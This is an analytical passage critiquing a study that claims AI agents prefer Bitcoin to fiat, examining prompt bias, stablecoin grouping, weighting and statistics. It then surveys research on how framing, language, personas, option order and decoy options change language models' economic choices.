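The researchers compare the division between saving and spending to periods when people saved in hard money and paid with something more liquid. Because the models arrived at this division without a hint, the researchers suggest it may be an "emergent optimal monetary structure for digital economies". Agreement among models is weak evidence of that, because models that learned from the same articles about Bitcoin and stablecoins would agree whether or not the articles were right.

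In 86 answers, all to questions about the unit of account, models proposed setting prices in units of energy or computing, such as kilowatt-hours or GPU-hours. The institute presents this as models inventing their own currency and stresses that no prompt suggested the idea. However, the system prompt describes the model as managing its own computational resources, so computing is one of the few concerns the character is certain to have. The judge's instructions also define the category in detail, so the researchers either expected such answers or added the category after seeing some.

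Seventeen models from five of the six developers gave these answers, but five models gave 51 of the 86. Each model answered every question nine times, so all 86 could come from as few as 19 model-question pairs. These answers were rare even for questions about the unit of account.

### What the prompts favour

The researchers named no currency in the prompts and gave no list of answers. The Bitcoin Policy Institute says it wrote the system prompt to avoid favouring any instrument. Leaving out the names removes one source of bias, but a prompt can describe an instrument without naming it.

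The system prompt tells the model to judge by reliability, speed, cost-efficiency, censorship resistance, programmability, counterparty risk, volatility and long-term value preservation. Censorship resistance means that nobody can block a payment or freeze a holding. Counterparty risk is the risk that an institution will fail to pay the holder what it owes. Bitcoin does well on both criteria almost by definition, while a bank deposit does badly, because Bitcoin has no issuer and an owner who keeps the secret key needs no bank.

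The list includes volatility, which counts heavily against Bitcoin, so it doesn't decide every question in advance. But it leaves out several properties on which ordinary money does well, such as how many sellers accept it, whether deposits are insured and whether a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment. Blockworks' *Will AIs choose bitcoin?* makes a related objection, that the researchers may have led the models with "crypto-coded terms" such as censorship resistance and programmability. People have spent a decade explaining online how crypto provides these properties, so it is unsurprising that a model trained on this text recommends crypto when a prompt uses the same words.

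The role also limits the choice, because an independent piece of software can't easily open a bank account. In one answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet argued that an agent "without legal personhood" risks having a financial intermediary freeze or seize its assets, and that holding its own Bitcoin keys removes this risk. That argument is sensible for the independent agent in the scenario, but not for an agent that buys supplies for a company with a bank account. Wu also attributes the result to this role and doesn't treat it as the models' unconditional preference.

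Some of the savings scenarios narrow the choice further. In one, the agent wants a form of storage "not tied to any single country's monetary policy or banking system", which excludes every national currency and every stablecoin pegged to one. A second agent wants to depend as little as possible on any single institution or platform, which counts against bank deposits and stablecoins with a single issuer. In a scenario about inheritance, the money must reach a successor agent in 10 to 20 years without ongoing management and without depending on the survival of any one institution. Another agent worries about the long-term erosion of purchasing power, the usual argument against holding cash. The scenarios about a five-year reserve, a shared treasury and an emergency fund have no such condition.

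These conditions can't explain the whole result. The models gave 324 answers to each savings scenario, and 1,794 of the 2,268 answers were Bitcoin. Even if all 1,296 answers to the four slanted scenarios were Bitcoin, the three plainer scenarios would still have 498 Bitcoin answers out of 972, so Bitcoin took at least 51% of those. But the models answered the plainer scenarios under the same system prompt, so this doesn't show what they would choose under different criteria.

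### What "rejecting fiat" means

The Bitcoin Policy Institute announced that models overwhelmingly prefer Bitcoin and "digital-native money" to traditional fiat. It based this on the 8,768 answers in which the judge found a concrete choice. Of these, 7,959 (90.8%) chose something other than fiat or bank money. But 3,013 of those 7,959 (38%) chose stablecoins, as the institute discloses in a parenthesis in the press release.

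A model that prefers USDC, a dollar stablecoin, to a bank transfer rejects the bank as a way to move dollars but keeps the dollar as its money. Dollar stablecoins lose as much value to US inflation as banknotes do. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Love to Hold Bitcoin and Spend Stablecoins, Study Finds* points out that the data look very different if stablecoins are considered an extension of the traditional financial system. Stablecoins and fiat together make up 76.6% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

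The same regrouping across all 36 models changes the picture considerably:

| Function | Bitcoin | Stablecoins and fiat together |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48.3% | 42.1% |
| Storing value | 79.1% | 12.8% |
| Unit of account | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| Payments | 36.0% | 58.3% |
| Settlement | 30.9% | 52.2% |

The near-tie in the unit of account matters most for the claim about fiat, because an agent that prices in USDC is in effect pricing in dollars. Bitcoin has a large lead only in savings.

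People who build payment systems have good reason to separate stablecoins from bank money, since the two move over different networks and under different rules. But for judging whether models reject state currency, it makes more sense to combine them, and the combined figures don't support the headline claim.

The judge's rules also widen the digital category by classing shares, bonds and real estate, like gold, as tokenised assets. In one answer, GPT-5 Mini praised short-term US Treasury bills because the US government guarantees them. If the judge followed its rules for bonds, it counted these loans to the US government as digitally-native money. The effect on the total is small, because only 99 answers fall under tokenised assets, and moving all of them to the traditional side would lower the 90.8% to 89.6%.

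### The headline depends on the mix of questions

Bitcoin's overall share of 48.3% gives equal weight to four functions, because the researchers wrote seven scenarios for each. Real agents have no reason to divide their decisions evenly. An agent that buys data and computing time all day may make hundreds of payments for every decision about its reserves.

Suppose that 10% of an agent's decisions concern storing value, 10% the unit of account, 60% payments and 20% settlement. Multiplying each share in the institute's results by its weight gives, for Bitcoin,

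$$0.10(79.1)+0.10(47.0)+0.60(36.0)+0.20(30.9)\approx 40.4\%$$

and for stablecoins

$$0.10(6.7)+0.10(29.5)+0.60(53.2)+0.20(43.4)\approx 44.2\%$$

Stablecoins now lead by about 44% to 40%, although no model's answers have changed. These weights are illustrative, not an estimate of what agents do. Weighting by the amount of money instead of the number of decisions might favour savings and put Bitcoin further ahead.

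Bitcoin leads overall only because of the savings questions. Across the other three functions, stablecoins lead by 42% to 38%. An agent that only saves and pays would choose the two equally often if about 19% of its decisions were about saving. The finding that models prefer Bitcoin for saving and stablecoins for payments is more robust than Bitcoin's overall lead, because it doesn't depend on how much weight each function gets.

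In the Bitcoin Policy Institute's totals, Bitcoin's share varies more by type of scenario than by developer. It runs from 30.9% for settlement to 79.1% for savings, a gap of 48 points, while the developers furthest apart, Anthropic at 68% and OpenAI at 26%, differ by 42 points. This contradicts the institute's own statement that the gap between developers was wider than any gap between scenario types.

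The overall shares also depend on which models were tested. Anthropic made 12 of the 36 models, and its models chose Bitcoin most often. If each of the six developers counted equally, Bitcoin's share would fall to 43.8% and the stablecoin share would rise to 36.9%.

### How much evidence 9,072 answers contain

The institute describes its data as "9,072 controlled experiments". The researchers paired 36 models with 28 scenarios and collected nine answers for each of the 1,008 combinations. The nine answers are probably not independent of each other, because a model that has picked Bitcoin for the five-year reserve is likely to pick it again when it reads the same words.

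Three of the nine answers are generated at temperature 0. The Bitcoin Policy Institute calls responses at that setting "fully deterministic", so two of the three add almost no information. Across the 30 models that accept a temperature setting, 1,680 answers are nearly redundant.

The models aren't independent of one another. Several are successive versions from one developer, and all were trained on large collections of text that probably overlap. If a popular argument for Bitcoin appears throughout that text, 36 models may repeat it without reaching the same conclusion separately.

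For the savings result, the small number of scenarios is an even tighter limit. The figure of 79.1% comes from 2,268 answers but only seven situations. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.791\times0.209}{2268}}\approx 0.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

If Bitcoin's share instead varies from one savings scenario to another with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for savings questions in general is about $20/\sqrt{7}\approx7.6$ points. Bitcoin's lead in savings would still be clear with this extra uncertainty. Smaller gaps, such as the 12 points between stablecoins and Bitcoin in settlement, are less certain.

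The researchers also compared results at the three temperatures. Bitcoin's share stayed between 48.1% and 48.7%, which the Bitcoin Policy Institute takes as confirmation that the preferences are "embedded in model weights". This shows that the overall figure isn't an accident of one sampling setting, but individual choices may still have changed between temperatures, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

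For example, suppose a model at temperature 0.7 picks Bitcoin 60% of the time in half of the scenarios and 40% of the time in the other half, for an average of 50%. At temperature 0 it always picks the option it leans towards, so it picks Bitcoin every time in the first half and never in the second. The average is still 50%, so the spread between the temperatures is zero even though the model's leanings were weak in every scenario. Comparing the temperatures separately for each scenario would show how much its choices changed.

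A sixth of the data couldn't have varied with temperature, because six of the study's reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) didn't accept a temperature or a seed. The Bitcoin Policy Institute collected all 1,512 of their answers at the default setting and notes that their temperature labels are nominal. More importantly, the prompts were the same at every temperature. If the criteria in the system prompt push models towards Bitcoin, they do so at all three settings, and the spread between settings stays small.

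The answers also share a judge, so one model's errors could affect all of them. The institute calls the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, independent, but it is also one of the 36 models under test. When tested, it often broke character or refused to take part, and it gave 93 of the 304 answers that the judge couldn't classify. Misclassification is unlikely to have decided the overall result, though. Bitcoin leads stablecoins by 1,365 answers. If the two were really tied, the judge would have had to mislabel about 680 stablecoin answers as Bitcoin, or nearly one in six of the answers it labelled Bitcoin.

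### The authors' caveats and their follow-up

The Bitcoin Policy Institute acknowledges some of these limits. It says that the framing in the system prompt may influence the results and that future work will test alternatives. It also says that the models' preferences don't predict real-world adoption and that the results "indicate training data patterns, not prescriptive recommendations". Its critics largely agree that the results reflect training data. Blockworks, for example, takes the study as evidence that the crypto community has filled that data with its worldview.

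The Bitcoin Policy Institute's public conclusions go far beyond what these caveats allow. The institute forecasts demand for Bitcoin infrastructure and tells policymakers and financial institutions to prepare for agents whose revealed preferences favour open systems. But a pattern in training text that doesn't predict adoption can't support a forecast of demand, and the models' answers aren't revealed preferences in the economist's sense.

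In an update for the third quarter of 2026, the Bitcoin Policy Institute put the same 28 questions to 13 newer models from nine developers. It kept the system prompt and the method of classification, used each developer's default sampling settings and again asked every question nine times, which gave 3,276 answers. The leading answer for each function was:

| Function | Original study, 36 models | Update, 13 models |
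|---|---|---|
| Storing value | Bitcoin, 79.1% | Bitcoin, 70.8% |
| Unit of account | Bitcoin, 47.0% | Fiat and bank money, 46.9% |
| Payments | Stablecoins, 53.2% | Stablecoins, 73.5% |
| Settlement | Stablecoins, 43.4% | Stablecoins, 46.9% |

The institute writes that the update reinforces its original finding. This is true of the split between saving and spending, but the update weakens the claim that models reject fiat. Fiat's share of the answers about the unit of account tripled from 15.7%. Those fiat answers alone make up 11.7% of all answers in the update, more than fiat's 8.9% share in the original study. Under the illustrative weights used above, stablecoin choices in payments and settlement alone would account for at least 53% of all decisions.

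These changes aren't necessarily a trend over time, since the two rounds tested different models from a different mix of developers. The update shows that Bitcoin's lead in savings wasn't limited to the first 36 models. It can't show whether that lead depends on the wording, because both rounds used the same criteria and savings scenarios.

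## How much does the wording of the scenario change the choice?

Changing the frame can move Bitcoin from the bottom half of a model's ranking to the top, even when the options stay the same. Wu's mid-2026 ranking experiment at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used eight instruments: US dollar cash, bank deposits, Treasury bills, gold, Bitcoin, Ethereum (another large cryptocurrency), an S&P 500 index fund and residential real estate. Each of the nine models ranked them ten times under each of eight frames, at temperature 0, with the instruments reshuffled each time. Of the 720 replies, 709 contained a usable ranking.

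| Frame | Bitcoin's mean rank (1 is best) | In the top three | Above Treasury bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve asset | 6.11 | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Store of value | 5.38 | 24.7% | 19.1% |
| Reliable money | 5.01 | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| Medium of exchange | 3.57 | 57.8% | 90.0% |
| Portfolio diversifier | 3.10 | 65.5% | 69.0% |
| Investment return | 3.02 | 77.3% | 88.6% |
| Crisis or capital controls | 1.51 | 96.6% | 96.6% |
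| Autonomous economic agent | 1.20 | 100% | 100% |

Some of these shifts are easy to understand. The owner of a Treasury bill has to sell it before spending the money, so Bitcoin has an obvious advantage as a medium of exchange. Bitcoin also has an advantage under capital controls, which are government limits on moving money abroad, because governments find it hard to block.

The averages hide some disagreement among the rankings. Bitcoin had a worse mean rank as a store of value than as reliable money, but it reached the top three almost three times as often. If Bitcoin's average rank was 2 in the 22 store-of-value rankings that put it in the top three, it averaged about 6.5 in the other 67.

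### Rank 5.38 and 79.1% for the same function

Wu's store-of-value result seems to contradict the Bitcoin Policy Institute's (BPI), in which 79.1% of answers to the savings questions chose Bitcoin. The difference in measures can't explain the gap. Wu reports an average rank and BPI a share of first choices, but only 24.7% of Wu's rankings had Bitcoin in the top three, so at most 24.7% had it first.

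The prompts differ in several ways:

| | Wu's store-of-value frame | The institute's savings scenarios | Can the data separate its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | No agent role | Independent AI agent | Partly |
| Criteria | No list like the institute's | Eight, including censorship resistance and counterparty risk | No |
| Time | Store of value in general | Often several years, up to 20 | Partly |
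| Task | Rank eight listed instruments | Name one instrument freely | No |

The evidence on the role comes from Wu's agent frame. Bitcoin's average rank there was 1.20 with the same instruments and ranking task, so it can win without an open question or the institute's full system prompt. However, the agent frame replaced the store-of-value frame. Wu didn't ask an autonomous agent to choose a store of value, so the difference between 5.38 and 1.20 could come from the new role, the new purpose, or both.

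Wu tested the effect of time in a smaller test on 11 models. Its list of instruments left out stocks and real estate and included balances at the payment services PayPal and Alipay. Bitcoin's average rank was 6.3 when the models ranked the instruments by how trustworthy they are as a store of value, and 3.1 when they ranked them by which is best to hold for 10 years. Neither question gave the model an agent role. A long horizon may explain some of the institute's result. But "best" also suggests growth, while "trustworthy" suggests safety, and this test can't separate the effect of those words from the effect of the horizon. In direct comparisons with a Treasury bill, the same 11 models never chose Bitcoin.

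The two studies also tested different sets of models. To find out what produces the 79.1%, a researcher could give the same models eight versions of each savings scenario: with or without the agent role, with or without the list of criteria, and as a ranking or an open question.

### Names and attributes

If the frame matters this much, models may be responding more to what an instrument does than to its name. To test this, Wu took the question about reliable money and described each instrument by eight yes-or-no attributes: legal tender, government backing, high liquidity, a history of more than 50 years, no counterparty, scarce supply, decentralisation and a yield. Bitcoin's profile had scarce supply and decentralisation, while the Treasury bill's had government backing, high liquidity, a long history and a yield.

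Wu then changed the names and the profiles independently. The models saw either real names or labels such as "Instrument 5", and either the real profiles or a version in which Bitcoin and the Treasury bill had exchanged theirs. In a fifth condition, an invented instrument called "Bitstone" had Bitcoin's profile. Averaging Wu's results for the nine models gives these ranks:

| Names and profiles | Bitcoin | Treasury bill |
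|---|---|---|
| Real names, real profiles | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Numbered labels, real profiles | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Real names, exchanged profiles | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Numbered labels, exchanged profiles | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| "Bitstone" with Bitcoin's profile | 5.5 | 2.9 |

With the real profiles, removing the names changed Bitcoin's rank by less than one place in every model. Swapping the profiles but keeping the names improved its rank by up to about two places. "Bitstone" ranked close to Bitcoin. Wu concludes that Bitcoin ranks low as money because of its attributes, and that its name has little effect.

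That conclusion holds when the name and the profile agree, but less well when they conflict. With exchanged profiles, Bitcoin ranked 1.25 places worse on average under its own name than under a number, and using the name changed its rank by more than one place in four of the nine models. Models may give less weight to a description of Bitcoin as government-backed because it contradicts what they have learned, which isn't a problem for a description of "Instrument 5". This can't be the whole explanation, because the Treasury bill fell by about two places with or without its name.

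Even without the name, a model could recognise Bitcoin from the description of a scarce, decentralised instrument with a short history, and "Bitstone" begins with the same syllable. These conditions show that the exact name isn't necessary for a low rank, but the models may still have drawn on what they learned about Bitcoin.

The experiment also can't show which attribute matters. The exchange changes six of Bitcoin's eight attributes at once, and Wu exchanged the profiles of only one pair. Across the eight instruments, seven of the attributes determine the eighth exactly, so no regression on these data can isolate its effect. Government-backed instruments, for example, are mostly also highly liquid. Invented instruments that differ in only one attribute would allow a cleaner test.

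Some of the coding is debatable too. Wu records Bitcoin as having a counterparty because people commonly keep it at an exchange. A profile for Bitcoin that its owner holds directly might have ranked higher.

### What the ten repetitions measure

At temperature 0, Wu's ten repetitions differ only in the order of the instruments. Wu calculated intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the recorded answers many times to see how much the average moves. These intervals therefore measure how sensitive the rankings are to order. They don't measure sampling error or how much the result would change with a new paraphrase or another set of models.

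Wu ran the swap experiment twice. The second run reproduced the complete ordering for four of the nine models, and no instrument's mean rank within a model moved by more than 1.1 places. Averaging over nine models reduces this variation somewhat, but the difference of 0.37 between reliable money and store of value is still too small to mean much. The difference of almost five places between the reserve-asset and agent frames is far too large for order to explain.

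Even at temperature 0, some providers can return different answers to the same prompt. In the ten-year question, DeepSeek R1 ranked Bitcoin anywhere from 1 to 7 across five repetitions.

### The same decision in another language

Translating a prompt should leave the decision unchanged, so it is a stricter test than changing the frame. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 22 languages. Each model chose between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number after a further wait of one to 36 months, at implied interest rates from 5% to 200% a year. The rewards were tokens so that differences between currencies couldn't affect the choice. GPT-4 chose the later reward in 29% of trials in Malay and 4.9% in Russian.

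To measure impatience, Goli and Singh estimated a yearly discount rate $\delta$. A reward of $r$ tokens in $d$ months has a present value of

$$\frac{r}{(1+\delta)^{d/12}}$$

At a discount rate of $\delta=2$, a token a year from now is worth a third of a token today. Goli and Singh cite studies that found rates below 1 in people. They grouped the languages by whether they normally mark the future in grammar, as English does with "will", or allow the present tense for future events, as German and Mandarin do. The 95% interval for GPT-4's estimated rate was 1.95 to 2.21 in the first group and 1.72 to 1.95 in the second. Earlier research had found that speakers of languages in the second group save more, so GPT-4 may have picked up a real difference between populations.

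Other results make this difference weaker evidence of a preference. When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, the intervals fell to 1.30–1.47 and 1.21–1.37. Reasoning therefore changed the rate more than the type of language did, and it changed the order of the individual languages. GPT-3.5's choices didn't change with the interest rate. GPT also translated the prompts, so some of the variation may come from the translations.

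Later work found much larger effects. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, told six models to decide for a user who could get money back by waiting an extra hour for an appointment. They varied the offer from €0.10 to €1,000 and estimated the amount at which each model would accept half the time:

| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese | English, user writes as "I" |
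|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 | €1.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 | €0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 | €4.41 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 | €2.49 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 | €2.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 | €6.74 |

Cedro and colleagues found that the pattern doesn't fit the cost of living, which they checked because a model might take the language as a clue to where the user lives and adjust for local prices. Llama is the most striking case. Its price stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 through all the English variations, including changes to the type of appointment and the user's gender, so a researcher who had tested paraphrases only in English would have called it highly stable. All six models are now old, so their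 prices are a poor guide to those of current models.

The language of the prompt can also distort a model's imitation of people. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of real survey respondents and asked them to choose between lotteries as those people. They summarised the choices with a coefficient of risk aversion, $r$, where 0 is neutral and higher values are more cautious. Real respondents in Nanjing averaged 0.13, while GPT-4o's simulated respondents averaged 0.36 with English prompts and 0.95 with Chinese ones.

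A gamble with an equal chance of paying 3.85 or 0.10, two payoffs from the Nanjing survey, illustrates the size of that difference. Under Song and colleagues' formula, a chooser with the English-prompt coefficient would accept a sure 1.51 instead of the gamble, while one with the Chinese-prompt coefficient would accept 0.67. The gap was much smaller in the other comparisons. For Hong Kong, GPT-4o moved only from 1.62 to 1.65. But in both cities, the Chinese prompts moved both models' results further from those of the real respondents, even though Chinese is closer to the respondents' everyday language.

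### Giving the model a persona

A persona is a description of the person the model must answer as. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) found that one adjective in the persona had a much larger effect than the choice of model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B complete a questionnaire that the broker Charles Schwab uses to assess investors. When the persona was only "an individual investor", the models' average risk scores ranged from 19.7 to 24.7. The scores fell to between 9 and 11.4 when the persona was "risk-averse" and rose to between 34 and 39 when it was "risk-seeking".

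Wealth had a similar effect. A persona with below-average wealth scored between 7 and 13, and one with above-average wealth scored about 30. For GPT-4o, the average score fell from 29.9 for a person in their 20s to 19.9 for one in their 50s. A user would want a financial adviser to adjust in these directions. But part of the effect comes from the test itself. The risk score includes questions about the investor's knowledge and past holdings, so a persona with no investing experience should score low even if its attitude to risk is the same as an experienced investor's.

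A persona can change one measure of a model's risk-taking and leave another almost unchanged. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on 400 invented biographies. Llama divided $10 between an S&P 500 fund and a Treasury note, putting an average of $6.33 into the fund for male personas and $5.11 for female ones. Liu and colleagues then offered the same personas gambles and sure amounts and fitted a curve in which a gain of $x$ has the value $x^{\alpha}$, where an $\alpha$ above 1 means a liking for risk. Llama's estimated $\alpha$ was 1.218 for male personas and 1.219 for female ones.

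Liu and colleagues suggest that the models can't connect a person's characteristics to a more complex decision. The prompt for the gambles also stated their expected value, which may have given the models a simpler rule to follow. OLMo's $\alpha$ was about 1.005 for both sexes, close to that of a chooser who compares each sure amount with the expected value.

A model may show poor judgement when it follows a persona. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama to classify the personas directly, it labelled 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men as risk-averse. Research on people finds that women are more cautious on average, but an average difference doesn't justify treating nearly every woman as cautious.

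A persona's effect on choices also shouldn't be taken as a preference the model already had. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares human players with models given risk personas in a game about competing to develop AI. Moving from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised the share of unsafe moves by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among 341 human players, scores on a risk test taken before the game had almost no correlation with unsafe play. Unlike the test score, which describes a person before the game, the persona is an instruction that the model reads before every move.

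### When a different answer is an error

A change in the answer is an error if both prompts describe the same decision. It can be sensible if the new wording changes the chooser's goal, the consequences of the options or who is affected by them. For example, a person or a model can reasonably rank cash first for paying rent and shares first for retirement.

At one extreme, Cedro and colleagues found an offer that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted or rejected depending on a single blank space in the prompt, even at temperature 0. The four-figure price for an hour's wait when the prompt was in Chinese is almost as hard to defend, because nothing a model could plausibly infer from the language would justify it.

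Adding information that a model could have worked out for itself is a less obvious case. *More Than Just Style* (2026) tested models on choices between risky options with and without a statement of the expected payoffs, keeping the odds and outcomes the same. Llama 3.1 8B changed 82.5% of its choices under one personality setting and 50.0% under a contrasting one. A model that had already used the odds correctly would have no new reason to switch, but switching may be an improvement if the model had originally got the arithmetic wrong.

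An instruction can also change a model's choice when it shouldn't. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) includes auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If bidders know what the item is worth to them, their best bid is that amount. A lower bid doesn't reduce the price they pay and may lose them a good purchase, while any extra purchase they make by bidding higher would be at a loss. Risk aversion is therefore no reason to bid less, but a risk-averse persona increased the models' average underbid from 2.67 to 4.71. With a risk-seeking persona, Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid by 8.40 on average.

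Researchers can test whether models respond to a frame's content or just its wording by writing several paraphrases of each frame. If answers vary little between paraphrases and a lot between frames, the models are responding to the content. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) used this approach with personas of increasing boldness, written in three styles. Risk-taking rose with the intended boldness in all three, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match in order).

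Wu's ranking experiment varied the frames but not the phrasing within them, so it can't provide the same check. The effect of the agent frame is probably partly a reasonable response to the agent's situation and partly an effect of wording. An independent program would have trouble using bank accounts, which is a good reason to rank deposits lower but a weaker reason to put Bitcoin above every other instrument in nearly every answer, particularly when the frame doesn't specify what the agent needs the money for. The difference between a "store of value" and something to "hold for 10 years" is even harder to judge, because people who ask about one often mean the other.

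## How much do the options, their order and the answer format change the choice?

Even when the wording of a scenario stays the same, a model's choice can change with the order of the options, their letter labels, the other options on the list and the answer format. These details matter a lot when the options are about equally good, but little when one is clearly better.

### Six tests of a consistent chooser

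Buchanan and Foster checked whether twelve models choose as if each portfolio had a fixed value. The menus below illustrate their six tests. "12% with 20%" means an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%.

- Completeness means staying within the menu. Offered A (5% with 10%) and B (12% with 20%), the model should answer "A" or "B" and nothing else.
- Reflexivity means ignoring labels. If A and B are both 10% with 30%, the model should pick each letter half the time.
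- Monotonicity means favouring an option that is better on both counts. If A is 12% with 20% and B is 8% with 30%, the model should pick A more often than B.
- Transitivity means having no cycles. If the model prefers 10% with 25% to 6% with 15%, and 14% with 35% to 10% with 25%, it should also prefer 14% with 35% to 6% with 15%.
- Continuity means having a point of indifference. Suppose the model compares 10% with 25% to a second portfolio with a deviation of 30%, whose return rises in steps from 4% to 18%. If it rejects the second portfolio at 4% and prefers it at 18%, the two must be equally good somewhere in between.
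- Independence of irrelevant alternatives means ignoring a useless extra option. If C (3% with 25%) joins the menu of A (5% with 10%) and B (12% with 20%), the odds between A and B should stay the same, because C is worse than both.

| Test | What the score measures | Lowest of 12 models | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Probability of a listed answer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | How evenly the model divides its picks between identical options | 0.000 | 0.836 |
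| Monotonicity | Share of menus where the better option leads | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Share of chains without a cycle | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Share of paths on which the preference switches | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence | How little the odds move when C appears | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The models did almost perfectly on monotonicity, continuity and transitivity, and much worse on reflexivity (whether labels change the choice) and independence (whether irrelevant options change it). This is partly because the tests are scored differently. The first three only check direction, so a model that picks the better portfolio 51% of the time passes the monotonicity test. The other two measure how far the odds move, so even a small shift lowers the score.

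The monotonicity result is still well supported. The seven models with published weights made 1,260 further comparisons of this kind and preferred the better portfolio in both orders every time. The evidence for continuity is weaker, because a model passes if its preference switches anywhere along the path. A model that jumped from near certainty for one portfolio to near certainty for the other would pass, so the perfect scores don't show that preferences change smoothly.

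Buchanan and Foster give the range for transitivity as 0.957 to 1.000, but their table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857, so about one chain in seven ended in a cycle. Cycles can cost a trading agent money, because if it will pay a little to swap X for Y, Y for Z and Z for X, a trading partner can take its money on every round. The test also included many easy comparisons, since one portfolio was better on both counts in a third of the pairs.

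Llama 3.1 70B scored lowest for completeness, giving about a quarter of its probability to answers other than "A" and "B". This may not be a refusal to choose, since Buchanan and Foster note that some models tend to begin with a formatting mark such as an asterisk.

### When the letter decides

When the menu offered two identical portfolios, nine of the twelve models picked one letter more than 95% of the time on average. Llama 3.1 8B split its picks most evenly, with 58% going to one letter. The scores of the Claude and GPT models are slightly too low because Buchanan and Foster estimated them from only 20 answers per menu. With that few answers, an indifferent chooser would average about 0.82 instead of 1. But none of these models scored above 0.072, so sampling error can't explain the result.

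Buchanan and Foster write that this bias has no economic consequence, because it appears only when the portfolios are the same and the buyer gets the same thing either way. Their appendix contradicts this. They showed each of the seven models with published weights every menu in both orders and counted how often it picked the same position both times, so that position and not content decided the choice:

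| Menu | Position decided | Average strength of preference, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio better on both counts | 0% | 6.1 |
| Higher return for higher risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Equal value under the fitted formula | 42% | 1.8 |

The portfolios in the last two rows differ, so a user could take on more or less risk depending on which one the software listed first. Using position to break a tie is harmless if the chooser is indifferent. The 14% is more worrying, because on those menus an attitude to risk should determine the choice. The figure ranged from 4% for Gemma 4 31B to 20% for Qwen3 8B.

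In these menus option A always comes first, so a preference for A could be a preference for the letter or for the first position. Buchanan and Foster swapped the portfolios, which changed both the letter and the position of each. This removes the combined bias but can't separate the effect of the letter from that of the position. Sometimes printing option B above option A would separate them. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews earlier experiments that suggest the bias comes mainly from the letter, though it describes the direction of the bias as disputed. Buchanan and Foster also replaced A and B with randomly chosen labels and found no meaningful difference.

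The bias varies between sets of menus, so a researcher can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere. Qwen3 8B favoured A by 0.30 logits on the menus that Buchanan and Foster selected for their main estimates, but favoured B by 0.97 logits on a random sample of menus from the same grid.

Asking a model to reason first helps reduce position bias on questions with a right answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) moved the correct answer among four positions and measured how much accuracy changed. The bias was smaller in larger models, and adding "Let's think step by step" reduced it in almost all of them.

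Buchanan and Foster found the opposite when they let four small models explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio. Reasoning also made the models more decisive, so the raw logits aren't comparable. Dividing each model's bias by its scale (the number of logits per unit of value) expresses the advantage of option A in percentage points of expected return:

| Model | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
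|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.0 | −1.9 |

After reasoning, Llama would give up about 14 points of return to stay with option A, and Qwen switched to favouring B. The two papers' results probably differ because reasoning about a question with a right answer tends to lead to that answer from any starting point. On a close trade-off, a model can argue for either side, and it may argue for the option it already leans towards. Buchanan and Foster also suspect that the written reasoning rationalises the bias. All four models are small, so larger ones may behave differently.

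### An option that nobody should pick

Adding an inferior option can change which of the other options people choose. In one example of this decoy effect, shoppers are choosing between a cheap product and a good one, and the shop adds a third that is slightly worse than the good one in every respect. The good one now looks better by comparison, and more shoppers buy it. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted the classic 1982 decoy experiment by Joel Huber and colleagues to language models.

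Buchanan and Foster's extra portfolio is worse than both of the others, so it doesn't make one look better than the other. Adding it still changed the odds of choosing one over the other in every model. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's score of 0.503 corresponds to a shift of about 1.1 logits. If a model picks B over A 80% of the time, a shift of that size changes the figure to 57% or 92%, depending on the direction. B stays ahead either way. In general, the extra option changes which portfolio the model picks more often only when the two are close.

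The score exaggerates the problem for decisive models because it measures the shift in logits, and the same difference in value produces a larger difference in logits in a decisive model. Gemma 4 31B has the worst score, 0.122, and Llama 3.1 8B the best, 0.920. But when converted into expected return using each model's scale, the shift caused by the irrelevant extra option is smaller for Gemma, at roughly 1.8 percentage points, than for Llama, at 4.2.

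Scale is only part of the explanation, though. Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same attitude to risk, with target scales of 1, 2 and 4. Their scores were 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496 respectively. If the larger scale had only magnified the original shift, the score at scale 4 would have been about 0.80.

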